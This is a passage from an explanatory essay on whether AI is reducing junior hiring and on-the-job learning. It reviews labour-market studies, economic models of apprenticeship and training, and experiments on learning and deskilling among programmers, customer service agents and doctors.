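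Their estimates rule out an average effect on earnings or hours above 2 percent. Early-career employment did fall in several of the occupations, much as in the United States. But the share of early-career workers changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. About 43 percent of workplaces gave such encouragement, so the largest fall it could account for is

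$$0.43 \times 0.33 \approx 0.14 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The share fell by about 0.6 percentage points in total, from about 8 percent, so even the upper limit explains only about a quarter of the fall.

Chatbots may also have helped some newcomers. Users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support and office work, where people can often choose their own tools. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. It isn't clear that chatbots made the moves possible, because people who have just changed occupation may find chatbots more useful.

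Comparing firms avoids some problems of comparing occupations but adds others. Suppose two firms each have ten juniors. One adopts AI and cuts to eight, and the other, expecting to adopt it soon, also cuts to eight. Comparing them would show no effect, although AI has eliminated four jobs. Early adopters may also be growing faster for other reasons or poaching staff from slower rivals, either of which would hide a loss too. The Danish comparison groups also overlap, since about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer gave no support.

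Humlum and Vestergaard checked for some of these problems. The eleven occupations together kept a steady 20 percent share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, so there was no sign of a large loss spread across adopters and non-adopters. This is reassuring about total employment but is weaker evidence about young workers, who make up a small part of it.

Hosseini and Lichtinger did find a fall in junior employment at American firms that adopted AI, but those firms were recruiting people to build AI into their work, which is a much bigger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot. They may have cut junior jobs because of AI, or they may already have been reorganizing. The Danish records also stop at the end of 2024, around the time the American decline becomes significant in comparisons within firms, and AI agents can do far more now. The Danish result is therefore good evidence that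 chatbots did not cause the early decline, but weak evidence about whether AI is reducing junior hiring in 2026.

Studies of whole occupations mostly find little as well. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Martha Gimbel and colleagues, found that the mix of occupations in the American workforce was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the acceleration began before AI was in wide use. It found no visible relationship between occupations' AI exposure and employment or unemployment. Their summary for Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, describes 33 months of broad stability. This stability is compatible with the payroll findings, because workers in their early twenties are too small a group to move the total much.

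*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports higher earnings in occupations exposed to these models and little or no effect on unemployment. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), by Dominski and Lee, reports no significant change in employment or unemployment over three years in the occupations whose exposure to AI rose most. An earlier version of that paper found lower employment and higher unemployment, so results of this kind can change with the method.

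### What would separate the explanations

A recovery in general hiring would provide the best evidence about the cause. Interest rates have fallen without closing the gap so far, but employers are still hiring slowly in most occupations. If hiring picks up and young people return to programming and customer service as quickly as to other work, the skeptics' explanation will look right. If employers hire more young electricians and health aides but not more junior programmers, AI will be harder to dismiss as a cause.

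Giving workers AI tools at different times would provide a clearer answer, as the different dates of dial service did for telephone operators. A large company could introduce the same tools to its offices in random order and compare junior hiring in the early and late ones. The random order would keep the most ambitious offices from choosing to go first. Managers in the late offices might still hold back on hiring because they know the tools are coming, so the researchers would also need offices that had not yet been given a date. The payroll records that started the debate don't allow even a simpler comparison of early and late adopters, because the firms are anonymous and researchers can't match them to the dates they began using AI.

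Researchers can test the other two explanations without an experiment. If remote work is responsible, junior hiring should recover at firms that bring their staff back to the office, whether or not they use AI. If the cause is the pandemic's harm to students' education, the gap should narrow as students who studied under normal conditions graduate.

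## The argument that junior work produces expertise

The fall in junior hiring, whatever its cause, has reduced the number of people getting practice in the exposed occupations. If people become experts through that practice, employers could profit from automating junior work for years before anyone noticed a shortage of experts. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* attributes the current productivity gains from AI largely to people who developed their judgment before AI existed. When those people retire, their replacements may know too little to get the same results.

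Routine work could support training because junior workers learn by doing it, or because the money it earns pays for someone to teach them. A junior lawyer may learn to spot a bad clause by reading three hundred contracts. Or she may learn it from a partner who can afford to spend an hour a week explaining contracts to her because her other forty hours earn the firm money. Economists have modeled both possibilities, and automation can damage training in either case.

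### Learning from the best experts

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, the economist Enrique Ide models how tacit knowledge passes between generations. Everyone works for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Experts differ in skill, and a novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. In the basic model, novices can't learn any other way.

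Each expert runs one project, which needs $N$ units of routine work. Machines can do $I$ of these units, and novices do the rest, so each expert hires $n = N - I$ novices. The project's output is

$$q\, m^{I} h^{n},$$

where $m$ is the productivity of machines and $h$, which is lower, is the productivity of novices.

There are as many experts as novices, so if each expert who runs a project needs $n$ novices, only one expert in $n$ can run one. Novices want to work for the most skilled experts, because they will inherit that skill and earn more from it later. The next generation therefore consists of copies of the top $1/n$ of the current one. In the simplest version of the model, the share of experts with at least $\lambda$ times the minimum skill is $\lambda^{-1/\theta}$, where a larger $\theta$ (between 0 and 1) means more experts far above the minimum. Setting this share equal to $1/n$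 gives the factor by which skill, and eventually output, grows each period:

$$1+g = n^{\theta}.$$

Growth is faster when each top expert trains more people. Now suppose that machines become able to do a further $\Delta$ units of routine work, so each expert hires $n-\Delta$ novices. After $k$ periods, output relative to what it would have been without the new machines is

$$\left(\frac{m}{h}\right)^{\Delta}\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{n}\right)^{-(1-\theta)}\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{n}\right)^{\theta k}.$$

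The first factor is the gain from replacing novices with more productive machines. The second is the gain from moving novices whom top experts no longer need to less skilled experts, who previously had nobody to work for them. The third factor shrinks every period because those novices learn from worse experts and then pass on what they learned.

Ide illustrates this with an example in which machines are twice as productive as novices, $\theta=0.5$, and the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Output at first jumps to 68 percent above its old path. It is 41 percent above after one period, 19 percent above after two, about level after three and 16 percent below after four. The discount rate in the example implies that a period lasts about ten years, so the gain would take about thirty years to disappear. These numbers illustrate the model and are not a forecast.

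The damage in this example comes entirely from who works for whom. Every novice still has a job, so a count of entry-level jobs would show no change.

The best experts automate anyway because they can't charge novices the full value of their teaching. A novice would pay for a place with a top expert but has no savings, and banks won't lend against knowledge because they can't repossess it. The most a novice can offer is to work for nothing. An expert who replaces a novice with a machine therefore ignores much of what that novice would have earned and later taught to others. Whether this loss outweighs the early gain from automation depends on how much weight one gives to future generations' income.

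The evidence that junior work produces expertise comes from outside automation. Ide cites a study of academic economists in which those who entered a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive in research for years afterwards. Arellano-Bover's finding that young workers learn faster at large firms also supports the argument. For AI there are only anecdotes, such as reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to have trouble attracting them.

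### Why a firm may not train people its profession needs

In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker set out another reason firms train too few people. Suppose a firm spends $60,000 teaching a graduate skills that make her worth $30,000 a year more to any firm in the profession. A rival that has spent nothing on her training can offer her nearly all of that $30,000 as extra pay. Her employer must match the offer or lose her, and either way it doesn't recover its $60,000. Each firm does better by leaving the training to others, so the profession can run short of experienced people even though every firm wants them.

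The risk is real in at least one setting. According to Ide's description of the same study, young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback, later wrote better code, and were more likely to leave for better jobs.

Becker's solution was for workers to pay for their own training by accepting lower wages while they learn. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano describes how this works in a law firm. The firm bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which covers the associate's salary and repays the firm for training before the associate can leave. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income and again risks paying to train associates who then leave for rivals.

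### Paying for training with simple work

*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) models the exchange of training for work when neither side can make a binding promise. The novice has no money and may leave at any time with whatever he has learned. If the expert taught him everything in the first year, the novice would have no reason to stay and work in return. The expert therefore teaches gradually and keeps everything the novice produces during training, and the novice stays because there is more to learn.

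In the arrangement that earns the expert most, the first lesson is free and teaches the novice enough to produce $1/e$ of a fully trained person's output, or about 37 percent. ($e$ is the mathematical constant 2.718.) The novice's output then grows at the rate of interest until he knows everything. If $\delta$ is today's value of a dollar paid next year and $F$ is a fully trained person's yearly output, the number of years the novice works for the expert and the expert's profit are

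$$T = \frac{1}{|\ln\delta|}, \qquad \text{profit} = T\,\delta^{T} F,$$

with $T$ rounded to a whole number.

Suppose a fully trained person in some profession produces $100,000 a year and the interest rate is 22 percent, which is unrealistically high but makes training last five years. The novice produces $37,000 in the first year, then $45,000, $55,000, $67,000 and $82,000, all of which goes to the expert. Each year's payment is worth $37,000 in first-year money, so the expert makes $185,000. If the novice left after the first year, his savings from that year and a skill worth $37,000 a year would together be worth about $250,000. Staying four more years for nothing and then earning $100,000 a year is worth the same, so he has no reason to leave. Real trainees do earn wages, and they pay for their training by producing more than their wages.

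Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add an AI that can do simple work by itself. A novice's work is then worth nothing to the expert until he knows enough to outperform the AI. The effect on training depends on the expertise leverage ratio, their term for the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above $e$, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below $e$, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI may end it.

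The threshold is $e$ because novices already started at $1/e$ of full output. If the AI can produce less than $1/e$ of full output, the free first lesson already puts the novice ahead of it and nothing needs to change. If the AI can produce more, the expert has to give away more knowledge for free and has less left to sell. The table adds AI to the example, using the 2013 formulas.

| AI working alone | Fully trained person | Ratio | Years of training | Expert's profit |
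|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $100,000 | – | 5 | $185,000 |
| $30,000 | $100,000 | 3.3 | 5 | $185,000 |
| $60,000 | $100,000 | 1.7 | 2 | $134,000 |
| $80,000 | $100,000 | 1.25 | 1 | $82,000 |
| $60,000 | $200,000 | 3.3 | 5 | $370,000 |

*Output per year; profit in first-year money.*

In the third row, the novice must start at $60,000 or more, which leaves only the last two steps of the old training, at $67,000 and $82,000. Shorter training is good for this novice, who learns everything in two years instead of five, but the expert may stop offering it. If recruiting and teaching a novice costs $150,000, the expert used to make $35,000 and now loses $16,000. Garicano (2025) also notes in the slides *AI and the Future of Talent* that the risk of collapse is greatest where taking on a trainee is expensive.

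In the table, the expert receives everything the novice produces. If the expert could get the AI's share of that output without a novice, training would be less profitable in every row with AI, including those where the ratio is above $e$.

### When automation leaves more people with expertise

The last row of the table shows how AI could make training more attractive. The AI does simple work as well as in the third row, but it also doubles what a fully trained person can produce, so the expert again has plenty to sell. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between AI's effect on the least useful trainee and its effect on the most advanced one. An employer could estimate the ratio by comparing what an experienced employee produces with AI's help to what the AI produces alone.

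Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give a reason to expect experts to become more valuable in some occupations. If a machine takes over an occupation's simple tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people qualify and their pay rises. If it takes over the hard tasks, more people qualify and pay tends to fall. Automating the simple tasks gives young people more reason to learn the job, but also makes the job harder to enter.

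In Ide's model, AI can speed up learning if it saves experts' time. Suppose an expert supervises one project with three novices, and AI cuts the novices per project to two. If AI also halves the time needed to supervise each project, the expert can run two projects with four novices, and more people learn from the expert. If the novices' work was what took up the expert's time, AI saves little of that time and fewer people learn. Growth also rises when technology creates new junior work. Spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic but gave junior analysts data to standardize and formulas to check.

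Training can shrink even if nothing prevents workers from paying for it. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, assume that workers can borrow freely and that firms compete for them. Some jobs have a career ladder, and others need no experience. On the ladder, if $\alpha$ is senior work's share of output and AI pushes junior pay down to $w_J$, senior pay is

$$w_S = \alpha\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{w_J}\right)^{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

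With $\alpha = 0.6$, junior pay is 40 and senior pay is 60 before automation. If AI does junior work 10 percent more cheaply, junior pay falls to 36 and senior pay rises to 64.4. The total is slightly higher, but more of it comes later. A young person who counts a dollar of senior pay as 75 cents today values the career at 84.3, down from 85, so some young people will choose another job. If AI halves the cost of junior work, senior pay rises to 95.2 and the career is worth 91.4, so more people want it.

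Asriyan and colleagues prove in their model that automation only just productive enough for firms to adopt always lowers long-run output, while sufficiently productive automation raises it. Preventing the loss would hurt workers who are already senior, because they gain the higher senior pay without having taken the lower junior wage. In US Census data on robots and software, Asriyan and colleagues find that employment fell more in industries where automation was concentrated in junior jobs. This fits the model, but the data measure employment, not workers' experience.

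Ide finds that the most dangerous kind of automation is mediocre automation, which replaces juniors while adding little to output, and Asriyan and colleagues find the same. In Garicano and Rayo's model, an AI that becomes much better at working alone is more dangerous than a mediocre one, unless it also improves experts' work. A forecast that AI will improve is therefore not enough to predict whether training will survive.

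### Surgeons who could no longer practice

The field evidence on how novices learn is richer than the evidence on automation's long-run effects. In open surgery, a trainee starts with small tasks and takes on more as senior surgeons come to trust her. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls instruments inside the patient from a console, often without needing a second person to help operate. American surgeons did more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73 percent more than in 2012, according to iData Research figures quoted by UC Santa Barbara.

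In *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, investigated how robotic surgery affected surgeons' training. He spent two years comparing robotic and open surgery at five hospitals and watched 94 operations totaling 478 hours, as quoted in SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). He then conducted blinded interviews at 13 other leading teaching hospitals with senior surgeons and with trainees whom those surgeons considered high-performing or average.

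Trainees usually learn surgery by gradually doing more, which worked well in open surgery but poorly in robotic surgery, where they had much less to do. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents got ten to twenty times less practice. The few who became skilled with the robot did so through what Beane calls "shadow learning", using methods that their profession discouraged or merely tolerated. They specialized early at the expense of general training, rehearsed away from real operations, and operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision.

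Most of these trainees didn't learn, even though they worked alongside expert surgeons at some of the best hospitals in the country. This casts doubt on Ide's assumption that working for an expert is enough to acquire the expert's skill, and it suggests that the model may understate the harm when AI lets senior staff work without help. Surgeons no longer needed residents for the part of the job that taught them most, but the hospitals kept employing them, so the problem isn't obviously about money.

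Shadow learning is a poor substitute for official training. In *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (The Conversation, 2018), Beane warned that it could produce a shrinking, highly specialized minority with the skill while most trainees lost it, and that hospitals wouldn't know how anyone was learning. In an article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, Beane reports the same pattern in other workplaces that bring in intelligent machines. The machines often move trainees away from chances to learn and experts away from the work.

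A study of this kind can show how learning fails but can't measure how much skill a profession loses as a result. The residents who found unofficial ways to learn may have been the most determined ones, who would have done well under any system. The robot in these operations did not make decisions, so it is more like an AI assistant that lets a senior lawyer work without juniors than an AI that replaces the lawyer.

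### Does most junior work teach anything?

Skeptics can reply that much junior work teaches very little. An earlier Kellogg Insight article on Rayo's research describes interns who copyedit spreadsheets, medical residents who spend much of their time drawing blood, and kitchen staff who chop vegetables for months, which is longer than they need to learn how.

This objection doesn't apply to Garicano and Rayo's model, in which juniors do simple work in exchange for training and the work needn't teach them anything. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) extends the idea to apprentices who work inefficiently hard at tasks unrelated to what they are learning. Automating the spreadsheets could therefore end the training even if the spreadsheets taught nothing. Ide reaches the opposite conclusion in an extension of the model, where automating tasks that involve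 no real contact with an expert raises output without slowing learning. Which conclusion applies depends on whether the employer would still teach people whose simple work it no longer needs.

A more practical objection is that employers can redesign training. Soundararajan, in *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job*, recommends changing junior roles so that AI supports learning. Some large employers say they are doing this. According to McKinsey Quarterly, Bank of America is taking on nearly 4,000 interns and graduates in 2026, as many as last year, in jobs it has reorganized around AI. In a survey of about 1,500 executives and senior recruiters, also reported there, nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring as expected it to decrease hiring. But a third of employers said AI had already reduced the tasks from which juniors learn basic skills.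 These are employers' own accounts, and they don't show what the new recruits have learned.

The models are only a partial answer to this objection. They take the terms on which firms train people as fixed, so they can't rule out a better design, but they do show that somebody would still have to pay for it. If juniors' work is no longer worth what they cost, the money could come from government, as in Singapore, where the state refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs for certified training, according to Silicon Continent. It could also come from competing firms that agree to share the cost, or from trainees who commit to lower pay afterwards. Rayo prefers that universities teach students enough to outperform AI from their first day at work, which would shift more of the cost to students and taxpayers. His proposal also assumes that people can gain judgment in a classroom, and Beane's residents,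 who already had medical degrees, are a reason to doubt that.

A third objection, which the models don't account for, comes from the history of automation. Routine work prepared few telephone operators for a higher job, and few bank tellers become loan officers. When machines take over jobs like these, people lose wages, and some lose a good start to their careers, but the country doesn't run short of experts twenty years later. The argument about expertise applies to occupations where senior people started in junior jobs and have learned most of what they know since then, such as surgery, law and software development.

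The occupations that depend most on training junior workers are mostly graduate occupations, where it is least clear that AI is behind the fall in junior hiring. Whether or not AI is the main cause, these occupations are training fewer people than they were and will have fewer experienced workers to promote in the 2030s.

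## Whether people still learn when AI does the routine work

People who still get junior jobs may also be learning less in them, because AI now does some of the work their predecessors learned from.

A manager can't tell from the finished work whether a worker who uses AI is learning. A junior accountant may prepare better tax returns with AI than last year's recruits did and still be unable to prepare one alone. To find out whether she has learned the skill, someone has to test her without AI and compare her with recruits who trained without it. The partner who reviews her returns already has the skill but may lose it through lack of practice. To measure that loss, someone has to compare his unaided work before and after he began using AI.

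Most experiments measure workers' performance while they have access to the AI, and the weakest workers usually improve most. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large randomized experiment with customer service agents on Alibaba's shopping platform, customer ratings rose most for the agents who started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who started with the highest. The experiment does not show how well the agents could work without the AI.

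### Customer service agents when the tool went down

The best workplace evidence that people can learn from AI comes from an earlier study of the same kind of job. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions by chat for an American business software company. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. During each chat, the assistant suggested replies that the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents got it at different dates, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it.

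Agents with the AI tool resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more, while agents with over a year's service saw no gain. New recruits started at about 1.8 problems an hour with or without AI. Those without it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 an hour, while those with it took two months and passed 3 an hour after five months.

Software failures sometimes cut off the AI's suggestions for minutes or hours, which made it possible to check whether these agents had learned or were only passing the suggestions on. During these outages, agents who had been using the tool finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster than before they had it. The gain was small in outages a month after an agent got the tool and larger after three months, as one would expect if agents were learning gradually. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions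 closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

The outage estimates are imprecise because outages were rare. They are also larger than the gain of 10 to 15 percent when the tool was working. Taken literally, they mean that agents worked faster without the suggestions than with them, so the chats during outages probably differed from the others. The economists could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. Agents who chose to follow the suggestions may also have been more eager to learn.

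The AI was compared with limited training. Before the company introduced it, training consisted of brief weekly coaching in which managers often just pointed out weak numbers. The result also provides little evidence about experts. The most skilled agents' chats became slightly worse with the tool, yet these agents followed its suggestions more and more often.

### Programmers learning something new

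*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found the opposite in a randomized experiment for the AI company Anthropic. The study recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use a chatbot that saw their code and could write the whole solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

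The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17 percent. They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. The largest gap was on questions about finding and fixing errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out each one, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

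Shen and Tamkin watched the AI group's screen recordings and sorted 24 of the participants into six patterns of chatbot use.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked AI to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked AI repeatedly to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
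| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got the code from AI, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Weighted by group size, these scores average 51 percent, so programmers without AI must have averaged roughly 66 to 68 percent. People who wrote their own code and asked the chatbot about concepts therefore learned about as much as people who had no chatbot. Only the two people who asked the chatbot about its finished code may have learned more, and that is too few to rely on. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it took longer and made no notable difference to the quiz score.

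Random assignment makes the overall gap credible, but participants chose how to use the chatbot. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better prepared, and would perhaps have scored well anyway. Most participants had at least four years' experience, so the experiment tested how programmers learn one new tool, not how beginners learn to program. Participants also received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to study a library they might never need again.

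Shen and Tamkin expected AI agents, which carry out a task with less human involvement, to reduce learning further. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested a related question by having 54 computer science students build a simple web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

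Students who used the agent built a better game in less time but understood their own code much less, by over 0.8 standard deviations. Novices using the agent produced code as accurate as experts' code but understood it less. When every student then had to add features without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, even though they started with better code. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the students who had used the agent did worse, but that adjustment is debatable because the agent had improved the starting code. The experiment measured whether students understood one program, not whether they became better programmers, and it had no group working entirely without AI.

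Reports from workplaces in the second half of 2026 are mixed. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (July 2026), most junior developers said that learning through AI was faster but shallower. In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors asked AI instead of senior colleagues how to write something, but they still asked seniors about business rules and system design. This could be a better use of seniors' time, or it could mean that juniors have fewer of the conversations in which a senior notices what they don't understand.

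More experienced developers sound more positive. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri and Sarma, 2026), published in October, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. About 37 percent described taking on work that had been beyond them, and developers also reported learning new skills with AI. In a November survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers gave lower ratings to many activities around writing code when they worked with AI, and they could ask it for information instead of reading the documentation. None of these reports includes a test without AI, so developers who can now do harder work may have learned only how to ask AI for it, not how to do it themselves.

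### Explanations or answers

Classroom trials are a poor substitute for studies of work, but they can test whether the design of the AI changes how much people learn, which the programming experiment could not. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high school students in Turkey one of two versions of GPT-4 for mathematics practice, one that readily supplied answers and one that gave hints. According to theslowpanic, in *the apprenticeship cliff*, both versions improved students' practice scores. After the researchers removed the AI, students who had used the version that supplied answers scored 17 percent below students who had practiced without AI. The students who had received hints showed no such loss. The researchers decided which version each student got, so the students' own curiosity can't explain the difference.

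An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. During the session, the AI group had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching.

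About half of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and about a third had it do the work. Students who asked for explanations kept their gains on the test. Students who had AI draft their essays wrote better ones in the first session, but that improvement disappeared when they wrote alone a week later. Students chose how to use AI here too, and gains tended to be larger among those with better grades.

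These results help explain why the evidence conflicts. In the Trio experiment, many programmers asked the AI for finished code, but the quiz tested whether they could reason about code. In the undergraduate experiment, the AI most often explained the material that the test then covered. AI seems to help people learn when it leads them to do more of the thinking a skill requires, and to hurt their learning when it does that thinking for them.

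The customer service agents who copied the AI most also learned most, which doesn't fit the idea that people learn less when they rely on AI. This is probably because the skill is knowing what to say to a customer, and each suggested reply is an example of it. The agents also stayed in the conversation and saw how customers reacted, whereas a programmer who pastes in working code may see only that it works.

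A common recommendation is that learners attempt a task before asking AI for help. The evidence is compatible with this advice but doesn't establish it. None of these experiments randomly varied whether people asked for help before or after trying, and in the Trio experiment, people who got the code first and studied it afterwards had the highest average score. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think early help could be harmful. In randomized trials with 1,222 people, AI improved performance at first, but people gave up sooner and did worse after losing access to it.

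### Doctors who worked without AI again

Losing a skill is harder to study than failing to learn one, because researchers need records of how well people worked before they had AI. Medicine has such records for colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

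Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen and was switched on or off according to the date. The doctors were very experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did with the AI switched off in the three months afterwards.

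The 95 percent confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have been hurrying, but the researchers had no record of how long each examination took.

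The patients also changed, but this doesn't easily explain the fall. In the second period they were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result.

The decline may also reflect the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The five women among the doctors had found adenomas in 37.5 percent of examinations before AI, far more than the 14 men, and their rate fell to 22.4 percent. The men's rate fell by only 2.9 points, which is not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the women account for about two-thirds of the total decline.

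When doctors did have AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which is also below the original 28.4 percent, although the difference is not statistically significant after adjustment. This is the most puzzling part of the data, because if doctors had only become worse at working alone, the rate with AI should have stayed at least as high as before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups had also become used to it. Busier clinics or different patients could just as plausibly have lowered detection both with and without AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani likewise warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

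*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill. A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), allows a better test. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across. One of them, Yuichi Mori, also worked on the Polish study.

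| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but their results without it were about the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results barely changed at any stage. The margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest gain or loss, particularly for the less experienced doctors, three of whom did no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

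Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps doctors who are used to having AI pay less attention on days without it, and recover once they know it isn't coming back. If so, the Polish doctors had picked up a bad habit, which is much easier to correct than a lost skill.

The Norwegian result is more reassuring about whether doctors lose skills when they use AI than about whether they still learn. The less experienced doctors were no better at finding polyps in their last phase than in their first, an average of 17 months earlier. If doctors at that stage normally improve, AI may have held them back. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stayed flat after about 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors may have had little left to learn. The study had no group of similar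 doctors who never used AI, which would have settled the question. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who trained with and without AI. It reports better later results for those who trained with it, but it included only six doctors.

### From a few weeks to ten years

The programming experiments took less than a day, and the customer service job takes only months to learn. A short study could overstate the harm, since a programmer who learns little about a library in an hour may learn it on a later project. It could also understate the harm if people who skip the basics can't learn the harder skills that depend on them. The quizzes mostly tested codified knowledge, such as how a library works. Nobody has measured whether juniors who use AI develop the judgment that takes a lawyer or an engineer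 ten years to acquire.

Longer records are hard to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, except among those linked to the teams for two elite competitions. This doesn't show that AI slowed them down, because people who were losing interest may have both turned to AI and stopped improving. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned, while experiments measure learning only on a small scale.

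To settle whether people still learn when AI does the routine work, a trial would have to follow real trainees for years. An employer with many offices could randomly assign each office one of three rules for new recruits. Depending on the office, recruits would use AI freely, have to attempt each task before the AI would help, or do the core tasks without AI for their first two years. Assigning whole offices matters because trainees who sit together would share tools and answers.

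Researchers would test every recruit each year, once without AI and once with an AI whose work contained planted mistakes. They would also have to keep testing recruits who left the firm, since those who struggled might leave first. If recruits who used AI freely were behind after one year but had caught up after five, AI would only have delayed their learning. If the gap kept growing, the early practice they missed would have been essential.

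The trial would need to be far larger than the existing ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. For the gap of 0.74 that Shen and Tamkin found, that is 29 people, close to the 26 they had. A lasting difference of 0.2, which would still matter across a whole profession, requires 392. Trainees in the same office tend to resemble each other, which under plausible assumptions roughly doubles the number, to about 760 per group and 2,300 in all. That is fewer than the nearly 4,000 interns and graduates Bank of America is taking on this year.

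Finding trainees to work without AI would probably be easier than keeping them from using it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. An employer would have to control the trainees' computers and accept slower work from some of them for two years.

One large technology company has run a randomized trial of an AI tool at work for more than two years. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, gives its dates as June 2024 to the end of December 2026 and lists "subsequent learning" among the outcomes. The trial also measures how often employees make and win pitches, so it seems to concern sales staff, whose skills may have little in common with those of a junior lawyer or programmer.

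## Human experts for AI oversight, and who will train them

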